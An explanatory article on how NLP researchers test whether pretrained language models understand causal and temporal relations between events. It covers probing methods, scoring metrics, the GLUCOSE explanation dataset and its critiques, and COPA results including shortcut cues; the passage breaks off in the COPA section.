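# Whether pretrained language models grasp causal and temporal relations between events, and how probing datasets measure this

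## Events, causes, order in time, and three ways to probe a language model

People who read a story infer which events happened first and which caused others, often without words like "because" or "after" to help them. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, have built many datasets to test whether computer systems can do the same. In recent years most of the systems tested have been pretrained language models, which are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text by predicting words. The results need careful interpretation, partly because the datasets define "event" and "cause" differently, and partly because researchers use "probing" for at least three different procedures.

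### Events and their order

A short story will serve for most of the definitions:

> Omar pulled a black loaf out of the oven. He had put it in at noon and fallen asleep on the sofa. The post came at half past twelve. At one the smoke alarm woke him, and he opened a window while it was still ringing.

An event is something a text describes as happening, such as Omar falling asleep or the post arriving, or a state it describes as holding. Researchers disagree about what counts. Mostafazadeh, Grealish and colleagues (2016), in *CaTeRS*, labelled the events in 320 five-sentence stories and left out most states, though they kept the "hungry" in "he was really hungry". Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, excluded hypothetical, negated and future events. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *MAVEN-ERE*, had people label 4,480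 Wikipedia articles and allowed causal links to events that did not happen. So "the post did not come" could have a cause in *MAVEN-ERE* but would not count as an event for Johnson, Ash and colleagues.

A temporal relation describes how two events lie in time: one happens before, after or during the other, or overlaps with it. In the story, Omar fell asleep before the post came, and the ringing of the alarm overlapped with the opening of the window. James Allen's scheme, the finest in common use, has thirteen such relations. Mostafazadeh and colleagues cut them to four, and Johnson and colleagues compared only when events start. Many datasets also have a label like "vague" for pairs whose order can't be determined from the text, such as Omar opening the window and taking out the loaf.

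Narration order, the order in which a text mentions events, often differs from the order in which they happened. In Omar's story, the loaf comes out of the oven in the first sentence, but he had put it in, slept and woken before that. Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote and labelled 360 passages, mostly personal narratives, and found that 23.9% of the event pairs with a clear before or after appeared in the text in reverse. Someone who assumed that events happened in the order they were mentioned would therefore be right about three times in four on those pairs, without understanding any of the stories. This makes narration order a shortcut, meaning a feature that yields right answers without the ability being tested. The shortcut is unreliable in ordinary text. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Models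 Temporally Grounded?*, found only a weak correlation there between the order of sentences and the order of events.

### Causes, and why order is not enough

A causal relation is a link in which one event brings about another or makes it possible. A cause does not start after its effect, so anyone who knows that the post came at half past twelve and that Omar fell asleep before then can rule out the post as the reason he dozed off. But an earlier event need not be the cause of a later one. The post came before the alarm rang and had nothing to do with it. Mistaking succession for causation is an old fallacy called *post hoc ergo propter hoc* ("after this, therefore because of this"), and many of the harder tests for language models are designed to provoke it.

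The constraint applies only to when events begin, so a cause can overlap with its effect. Mostafazadeh and colleagues give the example of a fire that burned down a house, where the fire started first but was still going while the house burned.

Within those limits, knowing how two events are causally related can settle their order in time, and vice versa. Ning, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Reasoning for Temporal and Causal Relations*, quote a news report that mentions deaths on the way to hospital and, in the next sentence, a car bomb that exploded on Friday. The grammar doesn't fix the order, but a reader can infer that the bomb caused the deaths and therefore exploded first. In another of their examples, a politician "raged after government's efforts to stifle protesters". The rage could have provoked the crackdown or the crackdown the rage, but from "after" a reader can tell that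 the crackdown came first and provoked the rage. This inference works only because the reader already assumes that the two events are connected. Ning and colleagues built a hard rule into their software that if A causes B, then A is before B, and it extracted both kinds of relation more accurately as a result.

Purposes look like exceptions to the rule that causes come before their effects. If Omar buys flour on Friday because he means to bake on Saturday, the baking seems to explain an event that came before it. The usual explanation is that Omar's intention caused the purchase, and he had the intention first. Datasets do not always make this distinction. *The Causal News Corpus* (Tan, Hürriyetoğlu and colleagues, 2022) labels sentences with "in order to" as causal and allows the goal itself to be the cause.

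The standard way to tell a cause from an event that merely came earlier is to ask a counterfactual question: if X had not happened, would Y have happened? The loaf would have burned even if the post had not come, but not if Omar had not put it in the oven. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on this idea in 1973, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces its later development. Three of the theory's difficulties matter for stories.

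- An effect may have a backup cause. Two assassins take aim, the first fires and kills, and the second, seeing this, holds his fire. Had the first not acted the victim would have died anyway, yet the first assassin plainly caused the death.
- Two effects of one cause can look like cause and effect of each other. The burning loaf set off the alarm and also filled the kitchen with a smell. It is tempting to reason that without the smell there would have been no burning, and so no alarm. Lewis blocks this by holding the past fixed: take away only the smell, and the loaf still burns.
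- Causes may only raise the odds. Turning up a dial that makes an explosion more likely can be a cause of the explosion, even though it might have happened at the lower setting.

Annotation guidelines tend to allow for uncertainty by loosening the test for causation. The guidelines in *Investigating Counterclaims in Causality Extraction from Text* (2025) require only that the effect be less likely without the cause. The cause must also come first, and it must be clear which event is the cause and which is the effect. "The vase fell and broke" meets all three conditions.

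The counterfactual test does not separate causing from enabling. Putting the loaf in the oven was necessary for the burning, but loaves go into ovens every day and come out unburnt, so in the ordinary sense it enabled the burning without causing it. Mostafazadeh and colleagues define both relations in terms of probability. A causes B if, in the context of the story, B most probably happens as a result of A. A enables B if, without A, B most probably does not happen. Their third relation, "prevent", covers an event that probably stops another. Roughly, a cause is sufficient for its effect and an enabler is necessary for it, and an event can be both.

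Whether an event is labelled a cause or a precondition depends on how strictly one reads "sufficient". Suppose Omar falls asleep with a loaf in a hot oven and the loaf burns. Under the definition in *CaTeRS*, falling asleep probably caused the burning, since the loaf would most probably burn while he slept. Wang and colleagues use CAUSE only when the first event makes the second inevitable, and *ESTER* (2021), a set of reading-comprehension questions about events, requires that the second event "will definitely happen". Omar might have woken in time, so under either of these definitions his nap would more likely count as a precondition. Wang and colleagues' dataset has 10,617 causes and 47,375 preconditions, so a score on its "causal relations" is mostly a score on preconditions. Johnson and colleagues asked annotators to distinguish the two but merged them for analysis.

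### What a pretrained language model is

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "so long and thanks for", after which words like "all" get a high probability and "wasn't" a very low one. Strictly, models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. Some older models, such as BERT, instead fill in missing words using the text on both sides. Researchers call the left-to-right kind "causal language models", but the term refers only to the direction in which the model works, not to an understanding of causes.

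In pretraining, the network learns to make these predictions from a very large body of text. No one teaches it what a cause is, but it can better predict the word after "he fell asleep and the bread" if it has learned that bread left too long in an oven burns. The research question is how much it has learned about such relations, and whether that goes beyond which words tend to occur together.

Researchers can then use the model in two ways. Prompting means giving it a piece of text, such as a story followed by a question, and reading the continuation. This does not change the network's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. A prompt with a few solved examples is called few-shot, and one without examples is called zero-shot. Fine-tuning means training the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes the parameters. Familiar chat assistants have already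 gone through one form of fine-tuning, called instruction tuning, on hundreds of thousands of questions, answers and other instructions. Their answers to a question about Omar therefore reflect that later training as well as the pretraining.

### Asking, fine-tuning and reading internal states

A probing dataset is a set of test items meant to reveal whether a model has a particular ability. GLUCOSE, for instance, contains people's explanations of events in short stories. Researchers use such datasets in three ways, and the same result means something different in each.

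The simplest way to probe a language model is to ask it. Qiu and colleagues let GPT models write an answer, and for Meta's LLaMA models they took whichever of "yes" and "no" the model gave the higher probability. This is the most direct evidence of what a model does when someone uses it, but right answers may come from word statistics rather than from the text in question. Ning and colleagues counted how often one verb's event precedes another's in a large collection of text, and found that "die" came after "explode" 85% of the time. A system with that statistic can order the deaths and the bomb without reading the report. In their survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) warn that multiple-choice questions in particular may let models rely on superficial cues, and that a final answer alone shows little about why a model failed. Wrong answers can also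 mislead, because a model may lose marks for the layout of its reply. Sakhawat and colleagues asked for large tables of relations, and the best of their five models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, put the wrong number of symbols in 18.3% of the rows it wrote.

The second way is to fine-tune the model on part of a dataset and test it on items it has not seen. Tan and colleagues took 3,559 sentences from news about protests, each labelled as containing a causal relation or not, trained BERT-based models on 3,248 of them and tested the models on the other 311. Success means that a pretrained model can learn to reproduce the labels. It is harder to tell how much of the ability the model had before fine-tuning, because it also learns the dataset's quirks, including its shortcuts. A higher score for a small fine-tuned model also does not mean that it understands more than a large prompted one. In 2023 Qiu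 and colleagues found that a small model fine-tuned to put events in order got 77% of pairs right, against 61% for GPT-4 with a few examples in the prompt, but the small model had been trained on that one task.

The third way is to examine the model's internal states, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text, rather than its answers. A researcher feeds in sentences for which the right label is known, records the numbers at some layer, and trains a small separate program, a diagnostic classifier or "probe", to predict the label from them, without changing the language model. If the classifier can tell from the numbers alone, on new sentences, that Omar's nap came before the alarm, then the states contain information about order in a form it can read. If it cannot, the information may be missing or may be in a form the classifier cannot read. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing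 Classifiers*, points out that a classifier's success doesn't show whether the model uses the information, and that classifiers can extract a good deal of information even from networks with random parameters, so the result needs a baseline for comparison.

### Reading the scores

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. It means little without the chance level, the score expected from random guessing, which is 50% with two equally common answers and 25% with four. When one answer is much more common than the rest, always giving that answer can score far higher than random guessing, so a model's accuracy should be compared with that score.

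Suppose a test has 20 pairs of events, of which 4 have a causal link and 16 do not. A model predicts a link for 6 pairs and is right about 3 of them, so it misses one real link and predicts three that don't exist. Its precision, the share of predicted links that are real, is 3 out of 6. Its recall, the share of real links that it found, is 3 out of 4. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is low if either one is low. Here it is 0.60. The same calculation for the "no link" answers gives 0.87. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the possible answers, so rare answers count as much as common ones.

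| | The model | Always answering "no link" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| F1 for "link" | 0.60 | 0 |
| F1 for "no link" | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

The model's accuracy is no better than that of a rule that never predicts a cause, but macro-F1 distinguishes the two. The gap between accuracy and macro-F1 is larger in real data with many labels. In the passages of Sakhawat and colleagues, always answering "before" is right for 60.7% of pairs but has a macro-F1 of 0.058, because its F1 is zero on the other twelve relations.

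F1 for a single answer can also make a model look better than it is. Most of Tan and colleagues' test sentences are causal, so calling every sentence causal gives perfect recall, a precision of 56.59%, and an F1 of about 72%. Their best model's F1 of 81.20% is less impressive by comparison. When they trained models on other collections of text and tested them on the same sentences, the F1 reached about 64%. That is lower than calling every sentence causal would give, though the models may have done better on the sentences without a cause.

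## Explaining the events of a story: the GLUCOSE dataset

Tan and colleagues trained models only to classify whether a sentence contained a causal relation. Writing an explanation of what caused an event in a story is harder. Mostafazadeh, Kalyanpur and colleagues (2020) set models this task in *GLUCOSE* (GeneraLized and COntextualized Story Explanations), and collected about 670,000 statements from crowd workers to train and test them.

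Elemental Cognition, the company that produced GLUCOSE, said it paid people to write such statements because language models learn from documents, which tend to leave out common sense. Hardly anyone writes "Falling down leads to being on the ground", because readers already know it. The company's researchers had asked XLNet, a language model of the period, more than 200 questions about time, space, causes and motives in a story. XLNet got about 20% of them right, although it scored above 80% on ordinary reading-comprehension questions.

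### Ten questions about one sentence

In the main example, a boy called Gage is riding his bike when a car turns in front of him. He turns the bike sharply, falls off and skins his knee. A worker reads the story and answers ten questions about one sentence of it, here the one in which Gage turns the bike. Mostafazadeh and colleagues call these questions "dimensions". Five concern what came before the event and five concern what came after.

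| | What the worker supplies | Answer for "Gage turned his bike sharply" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An event that directly causes or enables it | A car turned in front of him |
| 2 | An emotion or basic drive that motivates it | Gage wants safety |
| 3 | A location that enables it | Gage was close to a car |
| 4 | A possession that enables it | Gage possesses a bike |
| 5 | Some other attribute that enables it | (none) |
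| 6 | An event that it directly causes or enables | He fell off his bike |
| 7 | An emotion that it causes | (none) |
| 8 | A change of location that results | Gage was further from the car |
| 9 | A change of possession that results | (none) |
| 10 | Some other change that results | (none) |

The questions follow research in cognitive psychology, which suggests that readers keep track of a story's events and their order, where things are, why the characters act, and how they feel. Workers could mark a question as not applicable, and on average they answered 4.5 of the ten.

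Workers wrote each answer twice, once as a specific statement about the story and once as a general rule. For example, the specific statement "Gage possesses a bike Enables Gage turned his bike" is paired with the rule "SomeoneA possesses SomethingA Enables SomeoneA moves SomethingA". The letters show that the person who owns the thing also moves it. Workers could narrow a rule with a phrase in brackets, as in the one for Gage's fall, where someone who turns "SomethingB (that is SomeoneA's vehicle)" falls off SomethingB. People often turn vehicles without falling off them, so many of these rules hold only in the sense that the first event can lead to the second.

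Workers filled in slots for subject, verb, object and preposition instead of writing free prose. For some questions the verb had to come from a short list, so an answer about motives could only use "feels", "wants" or "likes". Mostafazadeh and colleagues chose this format, halfway between ordinary sentences and logical formulas, after pilot studies suggested that people would not agree much if they explained things in their own way. The format also made the answers much easier to score by machine.

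### Collecting the explanations

The stories come from ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories about everyday life that crowd workers wrote. Mostafazadeh and colleagues estimated the reading age of each story from its vocabulary and readability, and sampled 4,881 from those suited to children aged five to eight. They hired 371 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and assigned three to each pair of story and sentence. A submission took almost nine minutes on average and paid $1.60. The total of 670,000 includes both specific statements and general rules, so there are about 335,000 pairs of statement and rule.

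Applicants first had to answer at least nine of ten multiple-choice questions correctly. According to the appendix by Mostafazadeh and colleagues, the right level of generality was the hardest thing to teach, and the questions included rules that were too broad or too narrow. An expert then checked a share of each day's submissions and rated the workers from 0 to 3. Top-rated workers could earn more, and the team removed people whose work threatened the quality of the data.

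The pilot studies began with 18 dimensions and ended with the ten that workers could reliably tell apart. Workers disagreed so much about whether one event caused another or only enabled it that Mostafazadeh and colleagues merged the two relations into a single label, "Causes/Enables", for the two questions about events. GLUCOSE therefore cannot show whether a model knows that putting a loaf in the oven only made the burning possible, rather than causing it. The workers' disagreement is not surprising, since trained researchers also draw this line in different places.

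Those two questions, numbers 1 and 6, account for 18.1% and 16.4% of the rules, more than any others. Mostafazadeh and colleagues read 100 random samples for each and found that in 66% and 63% of them, at least one worker had added common sense from outside the story. In the rest, the workers had only linked events that the story already mentions. The paper counts these links as common sense too, which is fair, since the story never states that the car made Gage swerve. But picking a cause from the four other sentences is easier for a model than supplying a missing fact. In Gage's story, the sentence just before is the right cause for each of the last three events, so a model that always named the previous sentence would seem to understand causes well.

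### What older collections lacked

Two large collections of common-sense knowledge existed before GLUCOSE. ConceptNet is a network of short phrases joined by labelled links. Most of it is about categories ("apple is a fruit"), but some links are causal, such as "kill is motivated by revenge". ATOMIC has 877,000 if-then descriptions of some 24,000 everyday events. For example, if PersonX makes PersonY's coffee, PersonX gets thanked.

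Mostafazadeh and colleagues object that neither ties its knowledge to a situation. In ATOMIC, the possible intentions for "PersonX arrives the next day" include going on vacation and attending a reunion, and the possible effects include getting time to relax and meeting friends, but nothing links the vacation to the relaxing or the reunion to the friends. ATOMIC's relations are also all about people, so it cannot describe what happens to a snowman when someone knocks it down.

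The GLUCOSE paper measured how much of the dataset was new by searching ConceptNet and ATOMIC for entries with a matching relation and similar main verbs. It counted a match when more than half of the words overlapped. The overlap with ConceptNet was at most 1.9% on any dimension. The overlap with ATOMIC reached 7.8% on dimension 1 and 5.3% on dimension 6. Neither collection had any matches on the dimensions about location or possession. The paper describes these figures as a ceiling because the matching was lenient, but an entry that expressed the same idea with a different verb might not count, so the true overlap in meaning could be larger.

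### The test and how the answers were scored

In the test, a model receives a story, a sentence from it and the number of a question, and must produce a specific statement and a general rule. Because people often explain the same event differently, Mostafazadeh and colleagues kept only items on which the workers had agreed. All three workers had to be among the best rated and to have answered the question, and their specific statements had to share most of their wording. Two staff members then removed items with errors, leaving 500 story-sentence pairs, each with one to five questions answered.

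Three of the top-rated GLUCOSE workers judged the answers. They saw the story, the question and a shuffled list of answers from different systems, and rated each answer completely incorrect, almost incorrect, almost correct or completely correct. These ratings were converted to scores from 0 to 3.

Human judging is slow and expensive, so Mostafazadeh and colleagues also used BLEU, which measures how much wording two texts share. BLEU takes the proportion of words in an answer that also occur in a reference answer written by a person, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and combines the four proportions into a score from 0 to 100, with a penalty for answers that are too short. On the GLUCOSE test, BLEU scores and human ratings were strongly correlated (Spearman's ρ = 0.891). The researchers attributed this partly to the slots, which limit how an answer can be phrased, and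 recommended BLEU for future work on the dataset.

Individual scores can be bad even when the overall correlation is strong. Suppose the reference is "Gage turned his bike Causes/Enables he fell off his bike", and a model writes "Gage turned his bike Causes/Enables he got on his bike". The explanation is absurd, but it contains eight of the reference's ten words (counting "Causes/Enables" as one) and many of its longer word sequences, so its BLEU score is about 58.

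The choice of test items makes this worse. Agreement among the three workers was itself defined as an average BLEU score above 0.75 (75 on the scale used here), so the test consists of cases where people wrote almost the same words. These are likely to be the more obvious explanations, and probably include many that restate a sentence of the story.

### The results in 2020

Mostafazadeh and colleagues started with the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a left-to-right language model from OpenAI. They did not fine-tune the model. They gave it the story, the chosen sentence and a word such as "because", and had it continue the text. For questions with a fixed list of words, they let it choose only from that list.

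They then fine-tuned two versions of GPT-2 on data from the roughly 440,000 statements they had collected by then, leaving out all stories that appear in the test. One version wrote only the missing half of a specific statement. The other wrote the whole statement or rule, including a paraphrase of the chosen sentence. Last, they fine-tuned T5, a Google model of about the same size, to write the specific statement and the general rule together. T5 encodes the whole input before writing, so what it computes for each input word can draw on the words before and after it.

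The table gives the average rating over the ten questions, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Source of the answers | Specific statements (0–3) | General rules (0–3) | BLEU, specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, not fine-tuned | 0.84 (0.6–1.2) | – | 35.6 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned to write the missing half | 2.21 (1.8–2.5) | – | 59.2 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned to write everything | 1.97 (1.6–2.2) | 1.74 (1.1–2.1) | 57.4 |
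| T5, fine-tuned | 2.60 (2.2–2.8) | 2.30 (1.7–2.7) | 75.7 |
| Crowd workers | 2.80 (2.5–3.0) | 2.56 (2.4–2.7) | – |

The paper concludes that pretrained models do poorly on the task but, after fine-tuning, write explanations that "rival humans'". It also acknowledges a consistent gap between T5 and the workers. T5 did worst on general rules about the rarer kinds of attribute, for which it had the fewest examples.

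One test story shows what an answer near the top of the scale looks like. Karen makes a pan of lasagna and takes it to a party, where nobody wants any, so she eats it for a week. Asked what the cooking led to, a worker wrote that she brought the lasagna to a party. T5 wrote that she ate it for a week. That is true, and the cooking did make it possible, but the question asks for a direct effect, and T5 skipped the party and the guests who refused the food. For the same event, GPT-2 generated the general rule that cooking food causes people "to be turned away because of" it.

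The large gain from fine-tuning GPT-2 is hard to interpret because some of it must come from learning what a GLUCOSE answer looks like. Untuned GPT-2 had to continue a sentence after "because" without any examples of the answers the judges wanted. The fine-tuned versions were trained on a great many, and the judges had spent months writing in the same format.

The fine-tuned models' scores seem to reflect more than learning the GLUCOSE answer format. A nearest-neighbour program, which returned the rule from the most similar training example, did worse than untuned GPT-2 even though its answers were in perfect format. A model fine-tuned on ATOMIC also did worse than untuned GPT-2. When Mostafazadeh and colleagues removed the story from the input, every model did worse, so the fine-tuned models were making some use of the story.

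The judges also rated each answer separately. Nobody checked whether a model's answers about one story were consistent, for example whether the effect it gave for sentence two was compatible with the cause it gave for sentence three.

### Is the model explaining or copying?

Li, Martin and Callison-Burch (2022), in *CIS²*, argue that the GLUCOSE task mixes two abilities, working out which events are connected and describing the connection in good English. T5 could already write good English before fine-tuning. Every correct answer also contains a paraphrase of the chosen sentence, which is in the input, so a model can raise its BLEU score considerably by copying that sentence.

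They tested this by fine-tuning T5 several times to produce the same answers from different parts of the story. In one of their examples, someone has to fix a car but cannot find their tools, and only the last sentence reveals that somebody stole them the night before. A model given the story only up to the missing tools cannot identify the theft as the cause.

| What T5 could read | BLEU, specific | BLEU, general |
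|---|---|---|
| The whole story | 70.7 | 66.2 |
| Only the sentences before the chosen one | 35.9 | 50.4 |
| The whole story except the chosen sentence | 41.6 | 49.6 |
| The chosen sentence and those before it | 68.3 | 65.5 |

(Li and colleagues had less computing power than the original team, which is why their T5 scores 70.7 with the whole story and not 75.7.)

Removing everything after the chosen sentence lowered the BLEU score by only 2.4 points, while removing the chosen sentence itself lowered it by 29. Even on questions 6 to 10, where the answer lies in what happens next, hiding the rest of the story lowered the score only from 74.4 to 70.4. Part of this is harmless. If someone gives away a book, a reader can tell who has it now without reading on. And as Li and colleagues admit, a model cannot explain an event it cannot see. But most of a high BLEU score on GLUCOSE clearly comes from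 restating the chosen sentence, and a model can keep nearly all of that score without seeing much of what the explanation is about.

In their replacement task, CIS², the model reads the story and the question, then answers with the numbers of two sentences and the relation between them instead of writing an explanation. One of the two is the chosen sentence and the question determines the relation, so the model only has to decide which of the four other sentences to name, and guessing gives 25%. A T5 model that they fine-tuned on this task got 66.2% right. To compare this with the models that write full explanations, Li and colleagues converted each explanation to sentence numbers by finding the story sentence most similar to it. T5 fine-tuned on the original task then got 61.9%. The version that saw nothing after the chosen sentence was about 8% lower, and the two versions that could not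 see the chosen sentence did worse than guessing.

So T5 had learned something about causes from GLUCOSE, performing well above chance but well below what its BLEU scores and ratings suggest. Li and colleagues take their own model's 4.3-point advantage as a sign that training without the writing works better. That result is fragile because their "correct" answers also come from the automatic matching, and the ranking depends on how they measure similarity. When they matched sentences by BLEU, the original model won by 66.0% to 57.2%. For the final figures they sensibly chose Sentence-BERT, which compares sentences by meaning, but nobody had checked the labels by hand for the whole test set.

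A second problem is that many GLUCOSE explanations don't match any sentence. Gage's wish for safety, for example, isn't stated in the story, but CIS² still has to assign it to a sentence. Li and colleagues tried removing such items from the training data, found that the score dropped slightly, and put them back. The new task removes the copying, but it also removes the part of GLUCOSE that goes beyond the text, which may well be harder. Li and colleagues cite *TellMeWhy*, a set of 30,000 questions about why characters in ROCStories do what they do. Models did far worse than people on these questions, especially when the answer was not in the story.

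### Links that are not there

GLUCOSE also has no pairs of events labelled as unrelated. All its entries are causal relations that people wrote down, and its test includes only questions that have an answer. A model would therefore lose no marks for inferring causes between unrelated events.

In *Event Causality Is Key to Computational Story Understanding*, Sun, Chao and Li (2023) changed the task to deal with this. They kept questions 1 and 6, treated every pair of events without an annotated link as unrelated, and fine-tuned T5 and GPT-2 again on about 590,000 examples, with "Nil" as the correct output for unrelated pairs. They compared these models with four chat models that had not been fine-tuned on GLUCOSE. Each chat model got six solved examples and a new story with numbered sentences, and had to list the causal links as arrows from one sentence number to another.

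| Model | F1 for causal links |
|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuned | 61.5 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, few-shot | 60.8 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 59.5 |
| Yi-34B, few-shot | 58.0 |
| Llama 2 13B, few-shot | 51.7 |
| Falcon 40B, few-shot | 28.6 |

By 2023, a chat model given six examples could find the links about as well as a model fine-tuned on the whole dataset. The 2020 finding that pretrained models do poorly on GLUCOSE came from testing GPT-2. The chat models had lower BLEU scores (21.2 for ChatGPT-3.5 against 31.8 for T5), but they had not been asked to paraphrase, and Sun and colleagues rightly give the F1 scores more weight. These BLEU scores are also far below the original T5's 75.7, so the two set-ups are not comparable.

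None of the models scored far above 60, which may be partly due to the data. If a model finds a real link that the workers did not write down, this method counts it as an error. In a story about a man whose cat jumps on his stomach during a nap, ChatGPT-3.5 drew arrows from the man lying down to the cat's jump and to his waking up. GLUCOSE had both links, but the workers could easily have left out the second.

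Sun and colleagues also tested ChatGPT-3.5 on *COPES*, a set of 1,360 event pairs from ROCStories that does include unrelated pairs. The model got 74.3% of them right, with a macro-F1 of 69.5, compared with 70.3% and 67.3 for the best earlier system.

There appear to be no published scores on the original GLUCOSE test for models newer than these. Models from 2025 and 2026 would very likely beat a T5 from 2020, but how well they would do is unknown. A new score would also be hard to trust, because the dataset has been free to download for six years and its test answers may be in the models' training data, a problem known as contamination.

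### GLUCOSE as training material

If training on GLUCOSE teaches a model about causes and not just a format, it should also help on tests in other formats. Hosseini, Broniatowski and Diab (2021) tested this in *Knowledge-Augmented Language Models for Cause-Effect Relation Classification*. They turned GLUCOSE entries into ordinary sentences, ran a grammar checker over them, and used them to continue the pretraining of BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type. At this stage, they trained the models to fill in hidden words in sentences about causes, without showing them the tests' format. They did the same with ATOMIC-2020, a newer version of ATOMIC. They then fine-tuned all the models on each test in the usual way.

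On the dataset of temporal and causal relations that Ning and colleagues had used, their joint system got 77.3%, plain BERT got 79.1%, BERT with ATOMIC-2020 got 80.9%, and BERT with GLUCOSE got 83.9%. GLUCOSE also helped on COPA, a test in which a model chooses the more plausible of two causes or effects. BERT went from 75.5% to 79.9% and RoBERTa from 74.1% to 85.7%. In both cases GLUCOSE did slightly better than ATOMIC-2020, although Hosseini and colleagues used about 70,000 examples from GLUCOSE and up to 780,000 from ATOMIC-2020.

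These gains are less solid than they look. Each figure is an average over eight runs, and the plain models' results varied a lot between runs. For BERT on the first test, the standard deviation was apparently around 10 points, twice the improvement. RoBERTa's 12-point gain on COPA seems to come largely from a baseline that trained badly. Hosseini and colleagues report that RoBERTa with GLUCOSE got 89.6% of COPA's easy questions right and 83.3% of its hard ones, which offer no superficial clues, but an earlier group had already got 91.6% and 85.3% from RoBERTa without any extra knowledge. BERT with GLUCOSE still beat the earlier group's BERT by about five points on the easy questions and two on the hard ones, which suggests some transfer, but not much.

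In *ACCESS*, Vo, Qu and colleagues (2025) used GLUCOSE to look for everyday causal relations that do not depend on any one story. They grouped the general rules for questions 1 and 6 into 725 abstract events, such as "a person need money" and "a person get a job", and found 2,862 possible causal links between them. Three annotators judged each link from common sense alone and, if they disagreed, again with the stories in front of them. They accepted 39.6% of the links, compared with 61.5% of those proposed by a statistical method based on how often events occur in the same stories.

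The GLUCOSE workers may still have been right about their stories despite the low figure. One explanation connecting two groups was enough to make the pair a candidate, but Vo and colleagues counted A as a cause of B only if B would not commonly happen without A. Many links that make sense in one story would fail that test, as would many in which A only enables B. The low figure does show that the "general rules" in GLUCOSE are often not very general. Vo and colleagues also found that the language models they tested struggled to judge causal links between abstract events without a story, and that giving models the finished graph improved their answers to causal questions by up to 20%.

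Sun and colleagues prompted ChatGPT to map out the causes in a story before grading its quality, using GLUCOSE stories as solved examples in the prompt. The grades then agreed better with those of human readers.

The latest use of GLUCOSE has little to do with language models. In *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?*, Balogh (2026) rewrote 2,000 GLUCOSE events as states of the world before and after, then had an algorithm search for the smallest set of basic operations that could describe them all. The idea goes back to Roger Schank, who proposed in 1972 that all human events are built from about eleven primitive acts, such as moving, telling and handing something over. Balogh's version of Schank's list covered only 31.3% of the GLUCOSE events. The algorithm's list covered all of them, but more than half fell under a catch-all change of "status". Changes in what people own made up another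 20.2%, and changes in how they feel 11.4%.

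## Choosing the more plausible cause or effect

When a model writes its own explanation, someone has to judge the wording as well as the content. Multiple-choice tests avoid this by supplying the answers. The best known is the Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA), which Melissa Roemmele, Cosmin Bejan and Andrew Gordon published in 2011. One item says that a man broke his toe and asks which cause is more plausible, that he got a hole in his sock or that he dropped a hammer on his foot. Other items ask for an effect. BERT and RoBERTa did somewhat better on COPA after training on GLUCOSE.

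COPA has 1,000 of these questions, half for development and half for testing. The right answer comes first or second at random, so guessing scores 50%, as Gordon notes in *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*. People find the questions very easy. Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (2019) had three crowd workers answer each of 100 questions, and the majority was right every time (*When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*).

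### From word counts to chat models

The early systems worked from word counts. They measured how strongly two words attract each other in a large collection of text, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y)) ]

Here P(x, y) is the probability of finding both words together, and P(x) × P(y) is what that probability would be if the words occurred independently. If "hammer" and "toe" each appear in one story in a thousand, they would appear together by chance in one story in a million. If they appear together in one story in a hundred thousand, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is about 3.3. A system that uses PMI compares the main words of the question with those of each alternative and picks the alternative with the stronger association.

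Pretrained models later replaced word co-occurrence counts. Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues paired the premise with each alternative, putting the cause before the effect, and fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on the 500 development questions to score the correct pair higher. In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) prompted four chat models without giving them any examples.

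| System | COPA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Word counts, 2011 | 65.4 |
| Best word-count system, 2017 | 71.4 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 76.5 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 87.7 |
| LLaMA 2 7B, prompted | 75.2 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, prompted | 93.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted | 94.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus, prompted | 99.1 |

The fine-tuned models owed some of their ability to pretraining. BERT is pretrained partly to predict whether one sentence follows another, and using that prediction alone, it picked the right alternative about 66% of the time. When Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues left the networks unchanged and trained only a small classifier on their internal states, BERT got 71.7% and RoBERTa 76.4%.

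COPA stopped being useful for comparing strong models in about 2024, when Claude 3 Opus missed fewer than one question in a hundred and a better model could hardly score higher. e-CARE, a larger test from 2022 with the same two-choice format, left more room for improvement. Claude 3 Opus got 86.1% on it, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 3 8B, which were about one point apart on COPA, were almost four points apart. e-CARE has 21,324 questions, which crowd workers wrote by turning general statements about the world into causal facts and then into questions. It also has 13,048 written explanations, for testing whether a model can say why its choice is right.

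### Words that give the answer away

Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues tested whether models answer COPA questions by relying on unintended cues, like Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his handler's involuntary movements. They trained RoBERTa on the alternatives alone, without the questions, and it still chose the right one 59.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The right answer depends on the question, so the alternatives themselves must contain hints.

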